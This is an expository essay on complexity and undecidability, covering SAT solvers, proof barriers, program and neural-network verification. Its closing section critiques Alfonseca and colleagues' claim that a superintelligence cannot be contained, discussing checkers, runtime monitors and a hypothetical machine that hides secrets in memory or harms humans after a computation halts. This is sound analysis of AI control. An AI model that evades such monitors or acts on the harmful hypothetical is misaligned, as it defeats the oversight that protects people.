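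Lower bounds also usually describe how running time grows with input size, which may reveal little about running time at the sizes that matter in practice. Polynomial time, the usual standard for tractability, has the same limitation. Checking every group of 300 Facebook users to find one whose members are all friends takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps for n users. This counts as polynomial time because 300 is fixed, but the method is far too slow to use. Finding such groups is NP-complete only if the group size is part of the input.

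An approximate answer may be much easier to find than an exact one. Deciding whether a route of at most a given length exists through a given set of places is NP-complete in general. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one percent of the shortest possible length. Eurasia Review reports that proving his route was exactly the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

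Some problems are hard even to approximate. If every clause contains three different variables, a random choice of values makes each clause true with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations makes it false. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying a fixed fraction of the clauses larger than 7/8, even for satisfiable formulas.

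Lower bounds also depend on which operations are permitted. The lower bound for sorting assumes that a program can only compare items. Someone sorting exam papers with whole-number marks from 0 to 100 can put each paper onto one of 101 piles without comparing any two. Membership in P is less sensitive to such details because ordinary computers can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, though they may not be able to simulate quantum computers that efficiently.

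### Satisfiability in practice

Engineers turn questions about chips and software into satisfiability problems. To check that a new circuit behaves the same as an old one, for example, they write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. Carla Gomes and colleagues reported in a 2008 survey that solvers could often handle structured problems with over a million variables and several million constraints. A million variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, a number with 301,030 digits.

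Most modern solvers avoid trying all these combinations by learning from contradictions. The solver picks a value for one variable and works out what follows. For instance, if all but one of the items in a clause are false, the last must be true. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies a set of choices that caused it, adds a clause forbidding that combination, and goes back to an earlier choice. One such clause can eliminate an enormous number of cases. Formulas from engineering often have a structure that makes the learned clauses short and useful.

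Developers compare their solvers in an annual competition. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, whose team wrote the solver Mallob, reports these results for 2026:

| Track | Winner | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, one core | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 200 seconds | 301 |

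The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* specifies 300 to 600 formulas for the main track and requires solvers to certify their answers. The certificate can be a list of values that makes the formula true if it is satisfiable, and is a proof that another program can check if it is unsatisfiable. The cloud track allowed five times as much total computing time per formula as the parallel track, but its winner solved only one more formula than the parallel track's winner.

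The SAT Competition's organisers want difficult but manageable formulas, so its results do not show how often solvers succeed in industry. The organisers require each team in the main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least half of these should take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute, but the team's own solver less than an hour.

Solvers can still fail on quite small formulas. If the clauses are random, with three variables each and about 4.27 clauses per variable, even a thousand variables can be too many. Structured formulas can be difficult too, such as one encoding the claim that 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes with no more than one in each. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs that this is impossible grow exponentially with the size of the problem, as they do for the sawn-off chessboard. A solver that recognises that the pigeons are interchangeable can avoid this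 difficulty.

### Why codes need more than NP-completeness

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, because computers choose keys at random. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. But a polynomial-time algorithm might still solve 99% of instances, which would make a cipher based on random instances useless.

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a code based on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The intended recipient had to be able to decode messages easily, so the scheme used lists with a hidden structure. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method that broke the code by exploiting this structure, but it did not solve the general problem.

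The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large random primes. Factoring is not known to be NP-complete, and most researchers doubt that it is, so a fast factoring algorithm would break RSA without proving that P = NP. A practical algorithm for any NP-complete problem, however, could also be used to factor large numbers. P ≠ NP is therefore necessary for secure public-key codes but does not guarantee that they exist.

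In everyday computing, a problem's worst-case difficulty can differ from its typical difficulty. Fortnow argued in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances had already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while codes remained secure. Aaronson has since predicted that new algorithms will break some codes now in use. He is "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished results in this area, but much less sure what they are.

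### Proofs that cannot separate P from NP

The time hierarchy theorem shows that a diagonal argument can prove a problem intractable. But Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 why such an argument alone is not enough to prove P ≠ NP.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed type in a single step. The proof about the program opposite still works if all programs can use the same oracle, because when opposite simulates a program that asks the oracle a question, it can ask the oracle the same question. Mathematicians say a proof relativizes if it remains valid whichever oracle the programs share.

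Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A relativizing proof would have to hold with any oracle, so it cannot show that P ≠ NP, which is false with the first, or that P = NP, which is false with the second.

The first oracle solves any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so it can replace the search for a certificate. The second oracle reports whether a given string of 0s and 1s is on its list. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. Any such string is a certificate, which can be checked with one query. Without a certificate, a polynomial-time program can query only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ strings when n is large. Baker, Gill and Solovay build the list by taking each program in turn, choosing a new length, and answering "no" to all the program's queries about strings of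 that length. If the program outputs that the list has no string of that length, they add one that it did not query. Otherwise they add none. Every program is therefore wrong for at least one length.

Proofs that do not relativize can succeed where relativizing proofs cannot. PSPACE is the class of decision problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. IP is the class of decision problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" answer by making random choices and questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. A prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle in 1988 that makes IP and PSPACE different. But Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. *Diagonalization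 Without Relativization* (2026) attributes this success to arithmetization, which turns logical formulas into polynomials.

Suppose a prover claims that exactly K combinations of values satisfy a formula with n variables. Arithmetization replaces "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, where 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". The resulting polynomial equals 1 for combinations that satisfy the formula and 0 for the rest, so adding up its values for all 2ⁿ combinations should give K. The verifier can check this claim without doing the whole sum:

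1. The prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which should equal the sum over all values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = K and picks a random number r.
3. The prover has to justify the value g(r) in the same way, using the next variable.
4. After n rounds, the verifier calculates the one remaining value directly from the formula.

If K is wrong, a g that passes the check in step 2 must be wrong too. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so g(r) is almost certainly wrong, and the error very probably persists to the last step. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) The method needs a formula to turn into a polynomial, but an oracle provides only answers. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that adding arithmetization to relativizing methods is not enough to settle P versus NP.

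Another approach is to study circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. If some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than every fixed power of n, then P ≠ NP. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found in the 1990s that most existing lower bounds for circuits used what they called natural proofs. Such a proof identifies a property that a substantial fraction of all functions have, but that no function with small circuits has. The property must also be quick to test, given a table of all the function's values.

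A test for such a property would distinguish random functions from functions with small circuits. Cryptographers, however, think they can build pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but which no fast test can distinguish from random ones. If sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) says researchers have proved that P versus NP "cannot have a natural proof", but omits this condition.

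Razborov and Rudich's theorem does not apply to every kind of proof, and a recent result about a related problem may show a way around it. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the determinant without the minus signs, so for two rows it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no polynomial-size circuits using only addition and multiplication compute the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of this conjecture on 23 November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, which Aaronson thinks should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Lean has checked Anthropic's proof, but according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*,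 Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.

Valiant's conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, so proving it does not settle whether P = NP. For general logic circuits, lower bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a claimed improvement that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in another OpenAI paper. The claim is that detecting duplicates in a list needs at least about n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. If reviewers confirm this bound, it will be a major advance. But it grows more slowly than n², and proving P ≠ NP through circuit size would require a bound that outgrows every power of n.

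## What can still be done about an unsolvable problem

No algorithm determines for every program whether it stops, yet engineers regularly prove that particular programs do. They manage this by giving up part of what the theorem rules out, and they have four ways of doing so:

- Restrict the instances, so that the checker only has to deal with programs of a certain kind.
- Let the checker answer "unknown".
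- Accept some chance of error.
- Build the program together with its proof, so that nobody has to find a proof for an arbitrary finished program.

Linux restricts the small programs that users can load into its kernel, the core of the operating system, and lets its checker reject a program without proving that it would run forever. Users load these programs to filter network traffic, for example. One that never stopped could freeze the whole computer, so the checker, called the eBPF verifier, examines each program before it runs. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop, which guaranteed that the programs it accepted would stop. It now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end within a million instructions. Like most conservative checkers, it rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

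### Proving that a loop ends

The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot fall below some limit. This loop finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, a and b:

```
while a is not equal to b:
    if a > b:
        a = a - b
    otherwise:
        b = b - a
```

Each pass of the loop subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so both stay positive. The sum a + b falls by at least 1 each time and never drops below 2, so if it starts at 100, the loop ends within 98 passes. The same argument works for every pair of starting numbers.

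It fails on the loop behind the Collatz conjecture:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:
        n = n / 2
    otherwise:
        n = 3n + 1
```

Here n falls when it is even but rises when it is odd. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 passes. If the loop always ends, the number of passes remaining is a suitable falling quantity. But using it requires proving that this number is finite for every starting value, which is the conjecture itself.

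Some loops certainly end even though no single whole number measures their progress:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    ask the user to choose "left" or "right"
    if "left":
        x = x - 1
        y = any whole number the user likes
    otherwise:
        y = y - 1
```

A whole number that fell on every pass would limit how many passes remain, but the user can exceed any limit by choosing a large enough y. The loop still ends because the user can choose "left" only finitely often, since x never rises, and y keeps falling between those choices.

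Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko built a prover that handles such cases and described it in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006). It collects several quantities, such as x and y here, and checks that over any stretch of consecutive passes at least one of them falls. Checking single passes would not be enough, because a loop could alternate forever between lowering x while raising y and doing the reverse. If the check fails on some stretch, the prover uses that stretch to look for another quantity, though it may never find one. The researchers tried it on Windows device drivers, which operate hardware such as printers, and it could handle more than 20,000 lines of code.

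Termination provers now compete every year. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a contest with 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 tasks. In each task, a verifier tries to determine whether a program has one of six properties, such as always terminating. The termination tasks include Linux device drivers. SV-COMP (2026) lists PROTON, from Tata Consultancy Services, as the winner in termination, ahead of UAutomizer from Freiburg and AProVE from Aachen.

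A verifier scores two points for a correct proof, one for correctly finding a violation and none for "unknown". It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for passing a faulty program. Results vary enormously between groups of programs, as these examples from other parts of the contest show:

| Programs | Property | Tasks | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet test suite | no memory errors | 3,271 | 4,709 | 4,709 |
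| Programs with difficult loops | a given function is never called | 764 | 982 | 1,319 |
| Programs derived from hardware designs | a given function is never called | 1,224 | 450 | 1,951 |

Every task in the contest comes with an expected answer, so the contest mostly leaves out programs that nobody understands. The results show that verifiers can settle questions about many programs people write, but they do not measure how often verifiers would fail on software in general.

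### Accepting errors

Allowing a small chance of error can make a slow computation fast. To test whether a large number is prime, a computer can pick random numbers and use each one to look for evidence that the large number is not prime. In the test that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller, each try has at most a 1/4 chance of missing a non-prime. The chance that 20 tries all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

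Letting an algorithm flip coins does not make the halting problem solvable. Suppose a checker flips coins and, for every program, has at least a 2/3 chance of correctly answering whether it stops. A second checker could try the possible sequences of coin flips until those giving the same answer had a combined probability of more than 1/2. That answer would have to be right, because wrong answers have a combined probability of at most 1/3. The second checker would always be right without flipping coins, which contradicts the theorem that the halting problem is undecidable. So any algorithm for the halting problem, random or not, must have less than a 2/3 chance of being right on some programs.

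Engineers often put up with false alarms. Infer, a bug-finding tool from Meta, scored −104,028 on 6,789 SV-COMP tasks in which every program was correct. With 16 points off for each false alarm, it must have raised about 6,500 of them. The organisers ran Infer without its developers' help on a task that does not suit it, so this score is a poor guide to its everyday value. A programmer looking for bugs can dismiss a false alarm, but someone who needs a guarantee learns very little from a tool like this.

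### Is halting decidable for almost all machines?

The programs on which a checker must fail may be rare. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) gave a fast algorithm that settles the halting problem for a share of all n-state Turing machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

The proof by Hamkins and Miasnikov depends on a tape that has a left end, where the machine starts, and continues forever to the right. A machine that moves left from the first cell falls off the tape, which ends the computation. They count this as not halting, because the machine never reaches its halt state.

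Half of all possible machines move left on their first step and fall off immediately. If a machine has many states and moves right instead, it usually enters a state it has not used before. Among all the machines that behave identically up to that point, exactly half move left next and the rest move right. The head therefore moves as if a coin toss decided each step. About 69% of very large machines fall off within five steps, and George Pólya's work on random walks implies that a head moving this way eventually falls off with probability 1. So the algorithm only has to run an n-state machine for n steps and check whether it has halted or fallen off.

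Almost all the machines that this algorithm settles do nothing of interest. The argument also fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, an equally common definition, because the head then cannot fall off the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model "unsatisfactory" and leave the two-way case open. They could show only that, for every kind of Turing machine, about 13.5% of the machines are easy to settle because their tables contain no instruction to halt.

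In some programming languages, no such result is possible. Perl, for example, ignores everything after a line that reads `__END__`, so any program p has longer versions, made by adding this line and then arbitrary characters. If p and the end marker take up 100 characters, and there are 95 characters to choose from, then one in 95¹⁰⁰ texts of every greater length is a version of p. Suppose a checker for Perl is never wrong, and that the share of texts on which it answers "unknown" shrinks towards zero as the texts get longer. Once that share falls below one in 95¹⁰⁰, the checker must give a definite answer for at least one version of p. Trying longer and longer versions would therefore reveal whether p stops, for any p, and no algorithm can do that.

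*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can determine membership for every input in a decidable collection that contains nearly all inputs. Halting has this property for Hamkins and Miasnikov's machines but not for Perl. We can't infer much from either fact about the programs people write, which are nothing like random tables or random text. Hamkins and Miasnikov similarly note that most random texts would not compile as C++, so if these texts counted as programs, almost every program would be trivial.

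### Agreement between computers that may crash

Giving up part of a demand also works for impossibility theorems unrelated to undecidability. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved one about consensus. Several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages, which always arrive but can take any amount of time. The computers must use these messages to agree on one of the starting values, and every computer that keeps working must eventually decide. The theorem is that no deterministic method guarantees this if even one computer may crash.

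The difficulty is that nobody can distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Call a situation open if the group could still end up with either value. The proof has two parts:

1. Some starting situation is open. If all start with 0, the group must choose 0, and if all start with 1, it must choose 1. Change the starting values from 0 to 1, one computer at a time. If no situation along the way were open, the outcome would have to switch at some point because of one computer's value. But that computer might crash before sending anything, and the others would then have to reach the same decision in both cases.
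2. An open situation can always stay open. For any waiting message, there is an order of events that delivers it and still leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise the outcome would depend on a step by a single computer, and the others could not find out what had happened if that computer crashed.

Repeating the second part produces a run in which every message arrives but the group never decides.

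This run needs very unlucky timing at every stage, and random choices can prevent it. In a method that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, the computers vote in rounds, and any computer that finds no sign of a majority flips a coin to choose its next vote. The computers never reach different decisions. If fewer than half of them crash, then with probability 1 enough votes eventually match for the rest to finish, although finishing is not guaranteed.

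Another option is to make an assumption about timing. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that consensus is possible if message delays eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows the limit or when it starts to apply. Widely used methods such as Paxos and Raft take this approach. They may stall while the network is unreliable, but they do not produce conflicting decisions. Banks and cloud services rely on databases built this way.

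### Programs that come with a proof

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing, so no checker can confirm every correct translation. Xavier Leroy avoided this problem by writing a compiler, CompCert, together with a proof that its translations are correct. The proof, which is checked by the proof assistant Coq, establishes that if CompCert produces an output and the original program has a defined meaning, the output behaves as that meaning allows. CompCert may also report an error and produce no output.

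Leroy reported in 2009 that the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler itself made up 14% of these lines, proofs made up 76%, and the rest defined what programs in the various languages mean.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues provided independent evidence in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The mistranslations they found in CompCert came from parts outside the proof. After Leroy fixed these, they found no more in about six years of processor time. They found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler, but none in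 CompCert's.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with each other. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what a mathematical specification requires. The proof implies, among other things, that every request to the kernel finishes, so it settles a halting question about real software. It took up some 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. The team spent about 20 person-years on it, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two. The work also uncovered 144 bugs in the C code.

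They could do this because they designed the kernel to be provable and changed the code when a proof became awkward. An outside inspector given the same 8,700 lines without explanation would have had a much harder task.

AI may reduce the work of proving programs correct. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), which gives language models a formal specification and asks for a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, which automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27% in Lean. Most of these programs are far smaller than a kernel, but models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, Claude translated most of the fifth busy beaver proof into Lean, which is a much larger piece of work, although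 Claude had a finished proof to follow.

A proof assistant checks the proof that a program meets its specification, so even an unreliable author, human or AI, can produce a reliable program. People still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior.

### What a proof leaves out

A specification can easily be too weak. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order. A useless program that always returns an empty list could then be proved correct, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

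Proofs about software also rest on a model of everything underneath it. Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Nobody can remove the assumption about hardware entirely, because a proof can only refer to a description of a chip.

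Real chips have not always matched such descriptions. Researchers showed in 2014 that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which no ordinary model of memory allows. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data, so a proof based on a model that doesn't include time cannot rule them out.

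Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in 2017 by examining three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. All 16 came from the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the proved part. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that machine-checked proofs work, but the bugs show that a system with a proof can still fail.

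### Verifying neural networks

Training sets a neural network's parameters, so its designers cannot reason about each one as they would if they wrote it by hand. But many trained networks have a structure simple enough for a checker to analyze. They consist of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and often applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

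A typical question is whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain limits. For a network that steers aircraft, one might ask whether it ever reports "clear of conflict" when another plane is close and directly ahead. This question is decidable. Each ReLU node either passes its value on or outputs 0. Once we fix which nodes do which, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly determine whether they have a solution. With n ReLU nodes, there are at most 2ⁿ cases to try.

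Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the problem is NP-complete. They translated satisfiability for clauses of three items into a question about a network, using 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For the clause "x or y or z", the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + z)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. It replaces "not x" with 1 − x. Adding up the results for m clauses gives m exactly when all the clauses hold, so the formula is satisfiable if and only if some input of 0s and 1s produces the output m.

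A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the translation has to exclude these. Two more ReLU nodes can compute max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x), the distance between x and 1/2. Requiring this to equal 1/2 forces x to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used a slightly different condition, which wrongly allows x = 1/2 as well. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs this step and another gap in the proof. It also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so using shallower networks does not avoid the hardness.

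As with satisfiability solvers, worst-case difficulty did not prevent useful results. Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, so an exhaustive check could have involved 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their program, Reluplex, splits a node into cases only when necessary and rules out many cases at once.

For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved within eight hours in total that they never output "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks in about four and a half days and ran out of time on four others. It also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. However, Reluplex rounds numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards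 against rounding errors do not guarantee correct answers.

An annual competition tracks progress since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | the drone's motion remains stable |
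| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | the advice is right in given situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changing every colour value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | altering chosen pixels does not change the label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Under one of their two scoring rules, four other tools gave between 2 and 20 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and a tool that relies on sampling gave 437. The organisers needed two rules because rounding differences caused some inputs to violate a property on one computer but not on another. A proof about a network on paper may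 therefore not hold exactly when the network runs on a given chip.

Deployed language models are far beyond this range. These models are transformers, and the largest transformer in the table has 76,000 parameters. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion, some 13 million times as many. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. VGG-16 is much larger, but some of its verification problems cover changes to only a single pixel, and these leave most of the network's behaviour unexamined.

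Stating the properties to verify is an even greater obstacle than size. Verifiers need a condition on numbers, such as "this output is larger than that one", and such a condition can miss a lot. In the case of the sentence classifier, another network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines a box that contains the numbers for known rewordings. It does not check the network that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Nobody knows how to express "does not help anyone make a poison" as a condition on the numbers that go into and come out of a language model, so even a faster verifier could not check for it.

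## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Verifiers cannot handle today's large language models, but better verifiers might. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that the halting problem makes total containment of a superintelligence impossible in principle, however much verifiers improve. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence, an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

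### From halting to harm

Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output.
2. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it act in all other cases.
3. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running R on D will harm humans. No algorithm does this for every R and D.
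4. A superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans.
5. Therefore no algorithm solves the containment problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues do not define harm. They assume that someone has already defined it precisely enough for a computer, so the impossibility does not come from any vagueness in the word. To prove that no algorithm computes Harm, they take any Turing machine T and input I and write:

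```
haltharm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The first line of haltharm is harmless because T runs in isolation from the outside world. So haltharm harms humans exactly when T stops on I, and an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. This is the same reduction used earlier for the program that prints "heron", with harming humans in place of printing the word.

The proof is correct, but it does not depend on harm or intelligence. The formal definition of a superintelligent machine is also very broad. It requires only that the machine act on the world and that its program be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which a Python interpreter with unlimited memory can do.

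Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their point applies to ordinary software. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot answer that question. Any reason to fear a superintelligence more than a phone must therefore come from outside computability theory.

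They also apply Rice's theorem to both harm and superintelligence, and infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. However, they omit the theorem's condition that the property must be semantic. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that this condition may fail. He grants that harm is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's output. But a machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then output something innocent, and anyone watching the memory could read the secret. Whether a machine is contained may therefore depend on how it computes, and Fox concludes that the decidability of containment is still open.

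Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle the matter, but the proof with haltharm does not use Rice's theorem. It requires only a program that can run T harmlessly and then do harm, and a definition of harm that covers leaks from memory would normally still allow such a program. His objection is stronger against the claim about recognising intelligence. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on speed, which is not a semantic property.

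### The paper and the headlines

Two of the six authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society announced that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI is "fundamentally impossible". IMDEA Networks, another author's institute in Madrid, published nearly the same text under a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

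The paper is more cautious than either release. Its formal conclusion is that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that researchers have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They also narrowed their claim over time. In the abstract of the first version, posted in July 2016, they called "such containment" impossible, but by 2021 they wrote only of "total containment". Their title has no qualification, however, so the press officers did not invent the stronger reading.

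Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) quotes an email in which Manuel Alfonseca gave a weaker version, that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". This could mean that every control algorithm fails in some case, which is true of any algorithm that has to be exact. It could also mean that there is a single case in which every control algorithm fails. That is false, because for any single case, either an algorithm that always blocks or one that always allows gives the right answer.

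### Blocking more than necessary

Under the paper's definition, a control strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem therefore rules out an exact checker, one that is both sound and complete. A conservative checker, which stops every harmful run but also some harmless ones, does not meet the definition but still protects people.

The extreme case is to block everything. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps radio signals in, and object that people would lose the AI's enormous benefits. That is a fair objection to the cage, but there are options between blocking everything and blocking nothing. The Linux kernel's checker, for example, rejects some harmless programs but still admits plenty of useful ones.

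Every conservative checker must reject some harmless programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper who admits an AI assistant's program only after finding a machine-checkable certificate that it is safe. He proves that any sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of only about n bits. One such program, modelled on seek, searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound rulebook never yields that certificate, so the program searches for ever and is safe, but the gatekeeper can never admit it.

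Users would lose nothing useful if a checker blocked this program or the harmless versions of haltharm, which only run T forever. A harder case is a program that answers a user's question, runs T for one more step, and repeats this until T stops, at which point it does harm. If T never stops, the program is a useful assistant, but a conservative checker may well reject it. Its author can still delete T and submit the assistant alone. Blocking is a real loss when a program is useful and harmless and nobody can find a version of it that passes. The theorem does not show how often that happens.

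Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Like the results about random Turing machines, this is weak evidence about real software. His more useful suggestion is that the gatekeeper should not try to classify every program, but aim for a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. The list can omit harmless programs that nobody needs.

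Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we must accept, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. These errors can all be false alarms, so accepting them doesn't have to mean letting harmful machines through. Suppose that each program has some fixed probability of being the next one submitted. Some finite list of programs accounts for all but a millionth of the probability. There is a checker that admits the harmless programs on this list and blocks everything else, even if nobody knows how to find it. It never lets a harmful program through, and the chance that it wrongly blocks the next program is at most one in a million.

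Alfonseca and colleagues also claim too much when they conclude that mathematics limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee "a null catastrophic risk" from another. Their theorem supports this only if the first AI must also let every harmless program run.

### Stopping harm without predicting it

Alfonseca and colleagues reason that checking for harm must not itself cause harm, so the checker must simulate R on D in isolation. But a checker can also read the program, and if the only instruction is to print a sentence, it doesn't need to simulate anything. An exact checker is still impossible, because the proof rules out every algorithm, whether it simulates or not.

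The premise matters more for the explanation given to the public. In the Max Planck Society's release, the co-author Iyad Rahwan describes a checker that gets stuck, so that nobody knows whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain it. He says this makes the checker unusable. However, the AI remains blocked while the checker is working. If the checker rejects any program it hasn't cleared within a time limit, it always gives an answer, though it may reject some safe programs.

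A control strategy can also contain a program by monitoring it as it runs. In haltharm the harm is an explicit operation, so a monitor can stop the program when it attempts that operation, without determining whether T halts. This prevents the harm and lets every harmless program run undisturbed. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that watching a program catches every use of a single forbidden operation. The undecidability of harm therefore makes containment impossible only if the control strategy must decide whether a program is harmful before it starts.

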